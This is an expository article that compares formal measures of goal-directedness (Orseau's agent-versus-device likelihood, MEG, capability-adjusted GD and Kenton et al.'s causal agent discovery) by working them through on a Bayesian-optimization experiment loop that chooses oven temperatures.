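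Another path shows how much those options matter. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned back and went to another. An agent with a single goal scored 92.14 on this path, far worse than the device's 64.49. When Orseau and colleagues let their agents change goals occasionally, the agent's score fell to 30.30, better than the device's.

### Three observers of one campaign

The formulas carry over to the running example if the system is the optimizer (the second of the five boundaries), with readings as inputs and temperatures as outputs. This application to an experiment loop is new. The loop ran temperature 4 six times and the others once each, so the fixed-frequency device has a likelihood of

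$$M_d = \frac{4!\;6!}{14!} = \frac{1}{5{,}045{,}040} \approx 1.98 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Three people now judge the same ten choices. All assume that an agent's only goal here would be the highest value of the measured property.

A plant manager knows that temperature 4 is best and assumes that the loop knows it too. She compares an agent with that knowledge to the fixed-frequency device. A statistician uses the same device, but his agent starts without knowing which temperature is best and follows the loop's acquisition function, expected improvement, as the readings come in. A programmer accepts the statistician's agent, but her only device is the loop's own program. Given the readings, that program predicts every choice with certainty, so its likelihood is 1.

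| Observer | Correct choices | Agent likelihood | Device likelihood | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | 6 of 10 | 1/591,360 | 1/5,045,040 | 0.90 |
| Statistician | 10 of 10 | 1/11 | 1/5,045,040 | 0.999998 |
| Programmer | 10 of 10 | 1/11 | 1 | 0.08 |

The manager's agent likelihood is $1/(4^4 \times 11 \times 210)$. There are 210 ways to place four mistakes among ten choices, and each mistake could have been any of four temperatures. The statistician sees no mistakes, so those two factors drop out and his agent likelihood is $1/11$. This is 53,760 times hers, although both are looking at the same record and the same device.

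They differ over experiments 1, 2, 3 and 6, which the manager has to treat as slips and the statistician treats as exploration. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied the same confusion in robots that have to infer the preferences of the people they help. A robot might assume that a person already knows the best option and only slips now and then, so it copies the person's most frequent choice. Chan and colleagues proved that if the person is still learning, the pair can settle permanently on the worse option. A learner's mistakes depend on what it has seen so far, but the manager's formula treats them as independent, so she would still get 0.90 if the loop had run temperature 4 six times and then tried the other four.

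The statistician is right about the facts, since the software contains no statement that temperature 4 is best. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a similar choice for language models, judging a model's behaviour against its beliefs as well as against the truth. According to *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021), an observer who watches a single learner explore while it is still learning can work out the value of every option, whereas many sets of values may fit the finished behaviour alone.

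The statistician's goal, "run whatever has the highest expected improvement", arguably just restates the program. Orseau and colleagues allow it, because they let utility depend on the whole history and let the agent ignore the future entirely, but it is an odd goal. A plainer goal, in which the agent only wants its next reading to beat the best so far, does almost as well. This differs slightly from the loop's formula, which leaves out the noise in the next reading. At the sixth experiment, the expected gain in the record is 0.81 at temperature 4 and 0.59 at temperature 2, so this agent would have repeated temperature 4 where the loop tried temperature 2. It matches the loop on the other nine choices. Its likelihood is 1/440, and the probability of agency is still 0.9999.

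The statistician also doesn't need to know which acquisition function the loop uses. *Inverse Bayesian Optimization* gave three families of acquisition function equal prior weight and inferred the best fit for each of 28 people from their searches. If the statistician spread his weight evenly over three candidate functions, his agent's likelihood would still be at least 1/33, and the probability would stay above 0.99999. The human subjects were harder to fit. Many explored more than any of the standard functions allowed, so the researchers had to add parameters. They also had to design the task so that they could guess what each person believed about it, whereas a loop's surrogate can be inspected.

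The programmer's figure needs a different explanation, because her agent and device descriptions predict the same ten temperatures. The agent description gives those choices a probability 11 times lower only because it allows for errors that never occur. If she fixed the agent's error rate at zero, each description would have a probability of 0.5. The same would happen if she gave the device the same unknown error rate, much as Orseau and colleagues did with their maze devices. Without one of these changes, more perfect choices would lower her figure for agency, from 1/12 after ten to 1/102 after 100.

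Orseau and colleagues explain why the thermostat is a borderline case for Dennett by noting that "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. They contrast it with the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal of winning at Go can be stated in one line. A loop that uses expected improvement is closer to the thermostat, because a statement of its goal precise enough to predict its choices would have to include most of the program.

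### The fixed grid scores surprisingly well

The manager counts 2 correct choices out of 10 for the fixed grid, which runs each temperature twice:

$$M_g = \frac{1}{4^8 \times 11 \times 45} = \frac{1}{32{,}440{,}320}, \qquad M_d = \frac{4!\,(2!)^5}{14!} = \frac{1}{113{,}513{,}400}.$$

So she gives the grid a 0.78 probability of being an agent pursuing the best temperature, even though the readings never affect what it does next. The statistician also gets 0.78 if the grid runs temperatures 1 to 5 in order and then repeats them, with both runs at each temperature giving the campaign's first reading for that temperature. His learner would have chosen the same temperature as the grid only at experiments 1 and 9.

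The formula classifies the grid as an agent, which seems absurd, because an agent that nearly always fails is a simple description of evenly spread choices. An agent with five options and an error rate of 0.8 chooses completely at random and would be expected to make two correct choices in ten. Describing the grid this way requires fitting only one number, the error rate, whereas the fixed-frequency device requires four. Any other temperature would have served equally well as the agent's supposed goal.

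Random search benefits in the same way. If it runs the five temperatures 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, a common split, the manager's figure is between 0.61 and 0.70, depending on how many runs were at temperature 4.

The result is worse if the manager doesn't know which temperature is best and spreads her prior evenly over five goals, as Orseau and colleagues did with their four balloons. The loop's score then falls to 0.65, because four of the five goals predict its choices badly. The grid's score stays at 0.78, so the grid looks more like an agent than the loop does.

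Better devices fix most of this problem. Suppose the device's frequencies can depend on the last temperature, as they depended on the last move in the maze. A grid that runs 1 to 5 in order twice becomes easy to describe, because 2 always follows 1 and 3 always follows 2. The device's likelihood for the grid rises to 1/1,265,625, and the manager's figure for the grid drops from 0.78 to 0.04. Her figure for the loop drops only from 0.90 to 0.77. Alternatively, the manager could keep the fixed-frequency device and give half its weight to one that picks uniformly at random. She then gets 0.36 for the grid and 0.92 for the loop. If a test offers only one crude device, a high figure may reflect only how crude that device is.

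### How much rests on the prior

Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows and can compute. For a less subjective choice of devices, they propose including every computable one and giving a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. Those programs include an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the interpreter. To weaken that effect, they suggest a prior that also penalizes computing time. This would give agents an unfair advantage, because the formalism does not count the computation they use for planning, so Orseau and colleagues suggest squaring the weight on each goal to compensate. For a loop that scores five candidates almost instantly, penalizing computing time would do little to handicap the device.

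The programmer can soften her position by putting a weight of 1/1,000 on the loop's program and the rest on fixed frequencies. After the ten experiments she would then give agency a probability of 0.99. But if the program allows no errors, each further perfect choice slightly favours the device, and after 999 of them she would be back at 0.5. Evidence quickly corrects a prior when the descriptions predict different things, but an agent and a program with the same error allowance predict the same choices, so more data changes almost nothing once the observer has ruled out fixed frequencies.

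Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, sample goals at random instead of picking them by hand. They ask how much more likely a policy is to result from drawing a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy than from drawing a policy at random, and they train a classifier to estimate this ratio. In small artificial environments, their classifiers learned that policies which stay put tend to be the random ones. Whether the loop in the running example stays put would depend on how its state is defined. It repeats temperature 4 at the end, but its record grows with every reading, so it never stays put if the record is the state. Xu and Rivera also argue loosely that short-sighted policies score low, because many other policies serve a short-sighted reward equally well. Their measure might therefore rate the short-sighted loop below a planner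 that considers the whole campaign.

A prior can also come from another agent. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) trained one program to collect food in a 15-by-15 grid, then used its learned networks as an observer's prior about how agents behave. The observer watched a different agent head for an edge of the grid while a decoy moved at random. It learned to imitate the real agent far better than a random walk would, so in effect it distinguished the two. Kuhn and colleagues chose a prior agent similar in structure to the target and did not test a dissimilar one. An observer whose prior comes from agents moving around a grid could easily miss agency in a program that chooses temperatures.

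*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that this kind of dependence is unavoidable, because a measure of goal-directedness reveals only how well a system fits the framework someone used to model it. The gap between the statistician's answer (0.999998) and the programmer's (0.08) supports this argument, since neither of them has a fact about the loop wrong. The manager's case is different because she has a false belief about what information the loop has, and correcting it moves her to the statistician's figure. The observer chooses the two sets of descriptions, but once they are specified, anyone with the record will compute the same number.

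### Too few behaviours, and lucky ones

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) interpret the method as a claim about compression, that knowing an agent's goal should allow a much shorter description of its behaviour. One of their two objections is that if a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single yes-or-no choice, every description is already short and knowing the goal can't shorten it.

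The objection is right about the manager's test if there are two temperatures instead of five, because the agent formula and the fixed-frequency formula are then identical. Her probability of agency is 0.5 whatever the system does and however long she watches. The objection also affects anyone who looks only at the loop's final recommendation, which is one choice among five. If that choice is correct, the probability of agency is only 0.71.

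The full campaign leaves much more room for the descriptions to differ in length. Ten temperatures can form about 9.8 million sequences, so picking out one takes 23.2 bits. The fixed-frequency device needs 22.3 bits, the manager's agent 19.2, and the statistician's agent, given the readings, 3.5. A defender can therefore say that the objection rules out only very small cases and not ordinary campaigns, since real loops choose among far more than five recipes.

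The other objection is that the method looks only at what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be optimal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock just the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

The laboratory's version of the rock is a controller stuck at temperature 4. The manager counts ten correct choices out of ten and gives it 0.99, more than she gave the loop. If it had stuck at temperature 3, she would have given it about 0.0001. The statistician gives the controller stuck at temperature 4 only about 0.00003, because with readings like those in the campaign, his learner would have kept choosing untried temperatures and would have chosen temperature 4 only at experiment 2. An agent description that includes learning therefore reveals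 that the stuck controller was right by accident.

The comparison can't distinguish the loop from a robot that works through a prewritten list of the loop's ten temperatures and happens to get the same readings, because every observer gives both the same score. A defender can reply that such a coincidence is very rare. If the statistician added all 9.8 million lists to his devices with equal weight, they would together have a likelihood of about $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, and his verdict would barely change. That reply fails if somebody copied the list from an earlier campaign, which is easy to do in a laboratory.

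A stronger reply is to observe both systems for longer and under different conditions. Suppose both then test a second material, which does best at temperature 2. The robot repeats its list, while the loop runs temperature 2 six times and each of the others once. The manager knows both materials and scores all 20 choices together, against a device whose frequencies stay the same throughout. The robot's score falls from 0.90 to 0.03, and the loop's rises to 0.999. Changing the material comes close to the causal test that Kenton and colleagues prefer, which checks whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A robot with a separate list for each of the two materials would still pass, but it would fail once a third was added.

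## Degrees of goal-directedness: how well a goal predicts the loop's choices

Orseau and colleagues' method gives the probability that a system is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea from Dennett to measure how goal-directed a system is. It proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal.

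### From a goal to a prediction

The observer first draws a causal model, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. They then mark some variables as decisions and choose a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a system can pursue it well or badly. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. If there is only one decision, these policies choose action $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

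$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s])}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets the level of competence. At zero every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action takes over. MEG uses whichever of these policies best predicts the real system $\pi$, and subtracts the score of a uniform guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

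The sum runs over all decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system can observe when it makes decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best predictor gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average log probability of −0.50. A predictor that gave each direction a probability of 0.5 would score −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

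A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative and consistent avoidance is just as predictable. MEG is never below zero, and its upper limit is the sum of $\log |D|$ over all decisions. Doubling every utility or adding a constant does not change MEG, since $\beta$ adjusts to compensate.

### Testing the measure on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where a simulated agent starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind pushes the agent an extra square upwards 30 per cent of the time. The goal is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The researchers calculated MEG for this reward, and also for an unknown goal by training a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

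In the first experiment, the agent moved at random at a rate between 10 and 90 per cent, and otherwise took the best move. The score for the true reward fell from 2.4 nats at 10 per cent to 0.20 at 50 per cent and 0.001 at 80 per cent. The score for the unknown goal fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.10 at the same rates.

The second experiment used optimal agents but enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain the general decline by saying that more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The unknown-goal score stayed between 32 and 36 because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted that behavior well.

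An optimal agent scored 37.8 for the one-square goal, but an agent with 10 per cent random moves scored only 2.4. The formula probably explains much of this gap, because it treats serious errors as less likely than minor ones, and random moves beside a cliff are sometimes very serious errors. A low score can therefore mean that a system's mistakes don't fit the pattern the formula assumes.

### Scoring the ten experiments

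No published study appears to have calculated MEG for an experiment loop, so the calculations below are new. The system is the optimizer, its decisions are the ten temperatures, and each run has utility 1 at temperature 4 and 0 otherwise. In the first case, everyone knows that temperature 4 is best, and the loop also has this information.

The candidate policies then give temperature 4 some probability $p$ and share the rest equally among the other four. The loop ran temperature 4 six times in ten, so the best predictor has $p = 0.6$, and

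$$\mathrm{MEG} \approx 6\log 0.6 + 4\log 0.1 + 10\log 5 \approx 3.8 \text{ nats}.$$

The maximum is $10 \log 5 \approx 16.1$. Each run at temperature 4 adds 1.10 nats, and each of the other four runs subtracts 0.69.

The loop scores much better when only its final recommendation is counted. If it always ends on temperature 4, it scores $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ nats, the maximum for one choice among five. The fixed grid would also score 1.61 if the noise were low enough that its best reading always came from temperature 4. Random search could score at most 1.12, because it never tests temperature 4 in about 11 per cent of campaigns.

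The experiments themselves separate the methods better. The grid runs temperature 4 exactly as often as chance would, so its score is zero. Random search also has a MEG of zero, but an observer who watched a single campaign would give it about 0.6 nats on average, because choosing the best $\beta$ after seeing the record pushes the score up. MacDermott and colleagues call the average over recorded runs an unbiased estimate, which is true for any fixed $\beta$ but not for one chosen this way. A random search that never ran temperature 4 would get 2.2 nats for apparently avoiding it. One remedy is to fit the model to some choices and score it on others. *Inverse Bayesian Optimization* did this with people's searches, fitting on 80 per cent of the data and testing on the other 20 per cent, but each person had played at least 228 rounds. Ten choices are too few to split, so an observer of the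 loop would need more campaigns.

### When nobody knows the best temperature

The loop loses points for experiments 1, 2, 3 and 6 because the calculation, like the plant manager, assumes the loop already had the answer. MEG can avoid this error because its definition lets a decision depend on partial information. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' examples, a mouse doesn't know where it is and can only smell which direction the cheese is in.

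For the loop, the five true property values become hidden variables, and each decision depends on the readings so far. If the goal is now a high true value in each sample and each choice is treated separately, the candidate policies favour temperatures according to the surrogate's current predicted mean. With the readings from the running example, the best $\beta$ is about 0.37 and the loop scores 5.4 nats.

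The change of goal did not raise the score. If the surrogate's final predictions had been known from the start, the same goal would have given only 3.4 nats. The first four experiments would then have lowered the score by a total of 1.1 nats, but they lower it by less than 0.1 when the predictions start out almost equal, because no choice looks much worse than another. Experiment 6 still lowers it by 1.3, since the loop ran temperature 2 when temperature 4 had a much higher predicted mean. Policies that planned across the whole campaign would probably predict that choice better, because they would give some weight to the information it could provide. If the goal is instead an improvement on the best reading so far, which nearly restates the loop's program, the loop gets the full 16.1 nats, because slight differences between the surrogate's starting predictions make each of its ten choices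 uniquely optimal. Without those differences, each of the first four choices would tie with every other untested temperature, and the score would be 11.3.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* makes a similar correction by checking a language model's moves against the model's own representation of the grid it was navigating. The researchers trained a second network to read the model's internal activity and decode where the model represented itself and the goal. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. For the loop, two of the four experiments away from temperature 4 had the highest predicted mean when it ran them, and all four had the highest expected improvement. The loop's figures are more reliable because anyone can read the surrogate's predictions directly, while the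 decoder identified only about 70 to 75 per cent of grid cells correctly.

Including the unknown material also changes how the loop compares with methods that don't learn. MacDermott and colleagues show that raising $\beta$ improves the prediction only while the system achieves more utility than the policy used to predict it. When utility is averaged over all the materials possible under the surrogate, with no temperature favoured in advance, a method that doesn't use its readings achieves no more than random choice, so its best $\beta$ and its score are both zero.

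| Method | Material known, goal is temperature 4 | Material unknown, goal is a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Controller stuck at temperature 4 | 16.1 | 0 |
| Experiment loop | 3.8 | above 0 (5.4 in this campaign) |
| Robot repeating the loop's list | 3.8 | 0 |
| Fixed grid | 0 | 0 |
| Random search | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a stuck controller scores far higher than the loop, and a robot with a prewritten list scores the same as the loop. The second column avoids both problems only because it averages over materials. On this material alone, the stuck controller would still score 14.5 nats, because after its first reading it always runs the temperature with the highest predicted mean.

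*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* shows that if an experimenter explores at random and then commits to the best option, an observer who sees only the choices learns almost nothing about how good the rejected options were.

### A loop that runs on stored data

Researchers often test optimizers in simulated campaigns, taking results from a table of completed experiments instead of running new ones. Adesiji and colleagues call this retrospective benchmarking. For example, in *Benchmarking the Performance of Bayesian Optimization across Multiple Experimental Materials Science Domains* (2021), the acquisition function picks one point per cycle from a pool of measurements that the optimizer has not yet seen.

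MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero MEG for any utility its decisions cannot affect. Every policy then has the same average utility, so the most random policy with that utility is the uniform one, which predicts the system's decisions no better than a uniform guess.

Suppose the optimizer in the running example took its readings from a table instead of an oven, and the table returned the same ten numbers. The optimizer would choose the same ten temperatures. Its goal-directedness score would stay the same for a utility defined on the returned numbers, because its choices would still determine which number came back. For a utility defined on the physical samples, the score would be zero, because its choices could not affect samples that had already been made. In a live laboratory, the two goals are hard to tell apart because the optimizer gets a high number by having a good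 sample made.

MEG also depends on the rules for using the table. *RECOB* (2026) describes a benchmark that matches each proposed experiment to a measured row, reports that row's conditions and result, and then removes it from the pool. Under these rules, the loop could not run temperature 4 six times if the table had one row per temperature. With five rows and a budget of five, every method would use each row once. The total utility would be the same whatever the program chose, so its MEG would be zero even for the returned numbers.

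### How far the score depends on the observer

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on which variables the observer measures. Any deterministic system, including the fixed grid, gets the maximum score for a complicated enough goal defined on its own actions. A system can also score low because nobody measured what it is aiming at.

Smaller changes to the variables also affect the score. If the goal is to run either of the two hottest temperatures, the loop satisfies it seven times out of ten, but its score drops from 3.8 to 1.8 nats. Larger goals have the same effect in CliffWorld. If the laboratory offers 50 temperatures instead of five and the loop still spends six of its ten experiments on the best one, its score rises to 16.8 out of a possible 39.1 nats, so scores from laboratories with different search spaces are not directly comparable.

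If the loop's choices affect a later outcome, such as the life of a battery, only through a property of the sample, then the loop's goal-directedness score for that property, with the best-fitting utility function, is at least as high as its score for battery life. An observer therefore doesn't have to look as far ahead as battery life.

Another limitation is that calculating MEG generally requires running other policies in the same environment, which MacDermott and colleagues warn may be impractical for large problems. In a laboratory, this could mean running thousands of campaigns, so in practice the observer would need a simulation, and its errors would affect the result.

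MEG also depends only on behaviour under the conditions the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. One unlucky reading at temperature 4 could send the loop elsewhere for the rest of the campaign and lower its score without any change to the program. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions, as in Kenton and colleagues' causal approach, might distinguish a system's true goals from goals that merely happen to fit its behaviour.

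Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem is more fundamental than these limitations. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They argue that whether such a mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer formalizes the situation. MEG handles both cases better than they allow, because all policies earn the same utility and the score is therefore zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is correct, but it is a problem only if one reads the score as a fraction of the maximum, and MacDermott and colleagues present it as an amount of evidence.

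Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same movements in a simple maze. The loop's goal could likewise be temperature 4, a high property value or a high number from the instrument. The observer can compare scores only for goals they have already thought of.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that two mice watching each other create a causal loop, which the diagrams behind MEG do not allow, and that the game theory needed to handle it quickly becomes intractable. A laboratory would face this problem if people kept revising the objective in response to the readings, but in the running example they settle everything beforehand.

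From such cases they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. As with Orseau and colleagues' method, the observer's choice of inputs (here the variables, the goal and the range of materials) determines the score.

### Allowing for ability

A system can also score low because it lacks the ability to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, mix goal-directedness with capability. A noisier instrument, for instance, would probably lower the loop's MEG even if the selection rule stayed the same. They define goal-directedness as how fully a system uses the capabilities it has:

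$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the system's actual performance, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the best performance possible with its capabilities. A system that fully uses its capabilities scores 1, one that behaves randomly scores 0, and one that does worse than random has a negative score.

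In one of their tasks, which closely resembles an experiment loop, a language model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower and could measure each block as often as it liked, with an error of about 10 per cent. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated a single block's height, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block with that accuracy. In tests in March and April 2025, all the models took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. On a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and still built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't bring it up to its full ability.

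The formula gives a surprising result for the tenth experiment in the running example. Suppose the goal is to improve the final recommendation. The surrogate's own predictions imply an expected gain of 0.0232 from testing temperature 5, 0.0049 from a random choice and practically nothing from temperature 4, which is what the loop runs. Its goal-directedness on that choice is therefore

$$\frac{0 - 0.0049}{0.0232 - 0.0049} \approx -0.27.$$

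The gains are tiny, so the choice hardly matters to the laboratory. But the choice adds 1.3 nats to the loop's MEG if the goal is for each sample to have a high value, because temperature 4 has the highest predicted mean.

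## The causal test: would the loop choose differently if its actions had different effects

The methods described so far judge a system by what it does under the conditions it meets, whereas Kenton and colleagues propose changing those conditions. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit counts as an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe doesn't count, because it can't adapt.

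### Treating rules as variables

Turning this definition into an experiment requires a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. An experimenter intervenes on a variable by replacing its equation with a constant (for example, holding an oven at 300 °C) or with a different function of the same causes.

Kenton and colleagues' example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It decides to go left or right ($D$), ends up on one side ($X$), and either finds cheese there or doesn't ($U$). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore succeeds with probability

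$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and going left with probability 0.30, so a mouse that knows these odds goes right.

An ordinary causal diagram of this situation has two arrows, $D \to X \to U$, and doesn't show that the mouse's decision rule depends on the ice and the cheese. To show this, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. Here $\tilde{X}$ is the chance of slipping, $\tilde{U}$ is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, the two success probabilities swap and the mouse should go left. The same happens if the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. So arrows run from both $\tilde{U}$ and $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$.

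The mouse can respond only to changes it knows about. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) separates interventions made before the agents choose their policies, which the agents can take into account, from those made afterwards, which they can't. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting the mouse learn by repetition. A change to a mechanism lasts for many trials, so the mouse can adjust, whereas a change to an ordinary variable affects a single trial after the mouse has finished learning. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) also allows for interventions that only some of the agents can see, which are common in laboratories. A technician who puts a new material in the oven can tell a colleague, but the optimizer gets this information only through the readings.

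### From interventions to agents

Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1 finds the arrows. It holds all the variables except two fixed, varies one of those two, and draws an arrow if the distribution of the other changes. It then labels some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ is terminal if it passes two checks:

- $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the experimenter has stopped $W$ from affecting anything else. This suggests that $W$ matters for its own sake.
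- $\tilde{V}$ no longer responds to $\tilde{W}$ once the experimenter has stopped $V$ from affecting anything. This suggests that the response was for the sake of $V$'s effects.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule passes both tests. Finding cheese has no further effects in the model, and a mouse whose choices didn't affect its position would have no reason to care where the cheese was. The arrow from the ice fails because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if it found cheese half the time wherever it ended up.

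Algorithm 2 uses the terminal arrows to identify agents. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, and a utility, something the agent pursues for its own sake, if its mechanism has an outgoing one. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the example, the mouse's direction is a decision, the cheese is the mouse's utility, and the mouse's position is only a means to the cheese.

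Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct agents under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions affect its own utility, and separate agents have separate utilities.
2. Every agent makes the best possible response to every change in the mechanisms.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
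4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

Laboratories can easily violate some of these assumptions. When a human and a robot share one utility, Algorithm 2 merges them into a single agent, and it would probably do the same to a language model and a Bayesian optimizer that optimize the same measurement. The fifth assumption would require materials that respond to heat in any way the experimenter chooses. Nobody can make such materials, but a campaign can simulate them. In the online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, Roman Leventov objected that a mechanism nobody can intervene on is a product of the modeller's imagination. The reply from the paper's side was that the experiment only has to be possible in principle, because its main use is to make arguments about agents precise.

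### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring.

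Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. Once training ends, the policy stays the same even if its actions have different effects, so the policy alone is generally not an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

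In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, Ryan Carey asked how to decide what counts as a policy in a physical system. A spinal reflex, for example, could be a policy or just anatomy. Tom Everitt, a co-author, answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He hoped to work out a narrower notion of "proper agents", such as humans, which can adapt without evolving again.

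For an experiment loop, Carey's question has two reasonable answers, because the same program both learns and chooses.

### Case A: one experiment

In the sixth experiment of the running example, the optimizer uses the record of five readings ($H$) to pick a temperature ($X$). The oven then produces a sample with a true value of the property, here called its yield ($Y$), and the instrument returns a reading ($R$). The diagram for this experiment alone is $H \to X \to Y \to R$. Kenton and colleagues didn't consider experiment loops, so the analysis that follows is new.

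Given the earlier record, the loop tests temperature 2, even if a technician first swaps in a material that does best at temperature 5. If the new material had been in the oven from the start, the record would have been different and the sixth temperature might have been too, but the code that turns records into temperatures would have been the same. In this model, $\tilde{X}$ is that code. Changing the material or the instrument doesn't change the code, so no arrow runs into $\tilde{X}$ and Algorithm 2 finds no agent.

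This depends on treating everything the loop has learned as an input. If the loop refits its settings, a modeller could instead count those settings as part of the rule. The chemistry of the earlier samples would then affect the rule, and Case A would no longer be clear-cut.

### Case B: the whole campaign

Now let $X$ be the temperature the loop recommends at the end, $Y$ the yield of a further sample at that temperature, and $R$ that sample's reading. The ten experiments are no longer variables in the model, because they are part of how the recommendation comes about. The mechanism $\tilde{X}$ is now the distribution of recommendations over many repeated campaigns:

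$$P(X = x \mid \tilde{Y}, \tilde{R}) = \sum_h P(h \mid \tilde{Y}, \tilde{R})\,\mathbf{1}[g(h) = x].$$

Here $h$ runs over every record a campaign could produce, $g$ is the program that turns a finished record into a recommendation, and the last factor is 1 if that recommendation is $x$ and 0 otherwise. Changing the chemistry changes the recommendations by changing the probability of each record, while $g$ stays the same.

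For example, suppose we swap the material's behaviour at temperatures 2 and 4, and each temperature gives the readings the other gave before, in the same order. The loop then runs as follows.

| Experiment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original material | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Swapped material | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

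The first four choices are identical. With the swapped material, temperature 4 gives a reading of only 60, so the best reading before the fifth experiment is 63. The untried temperature 2 then has the highest score, 1.91, followed by temperature 5 at 1.15. The loop tries temperature 2, gets a reading of 70, stays there and recommends it. The recommendation changed with the chemistry, so there is an arrow from $\tilde{Y}$ to $\tilde{X}$, and Case B contains an agent.

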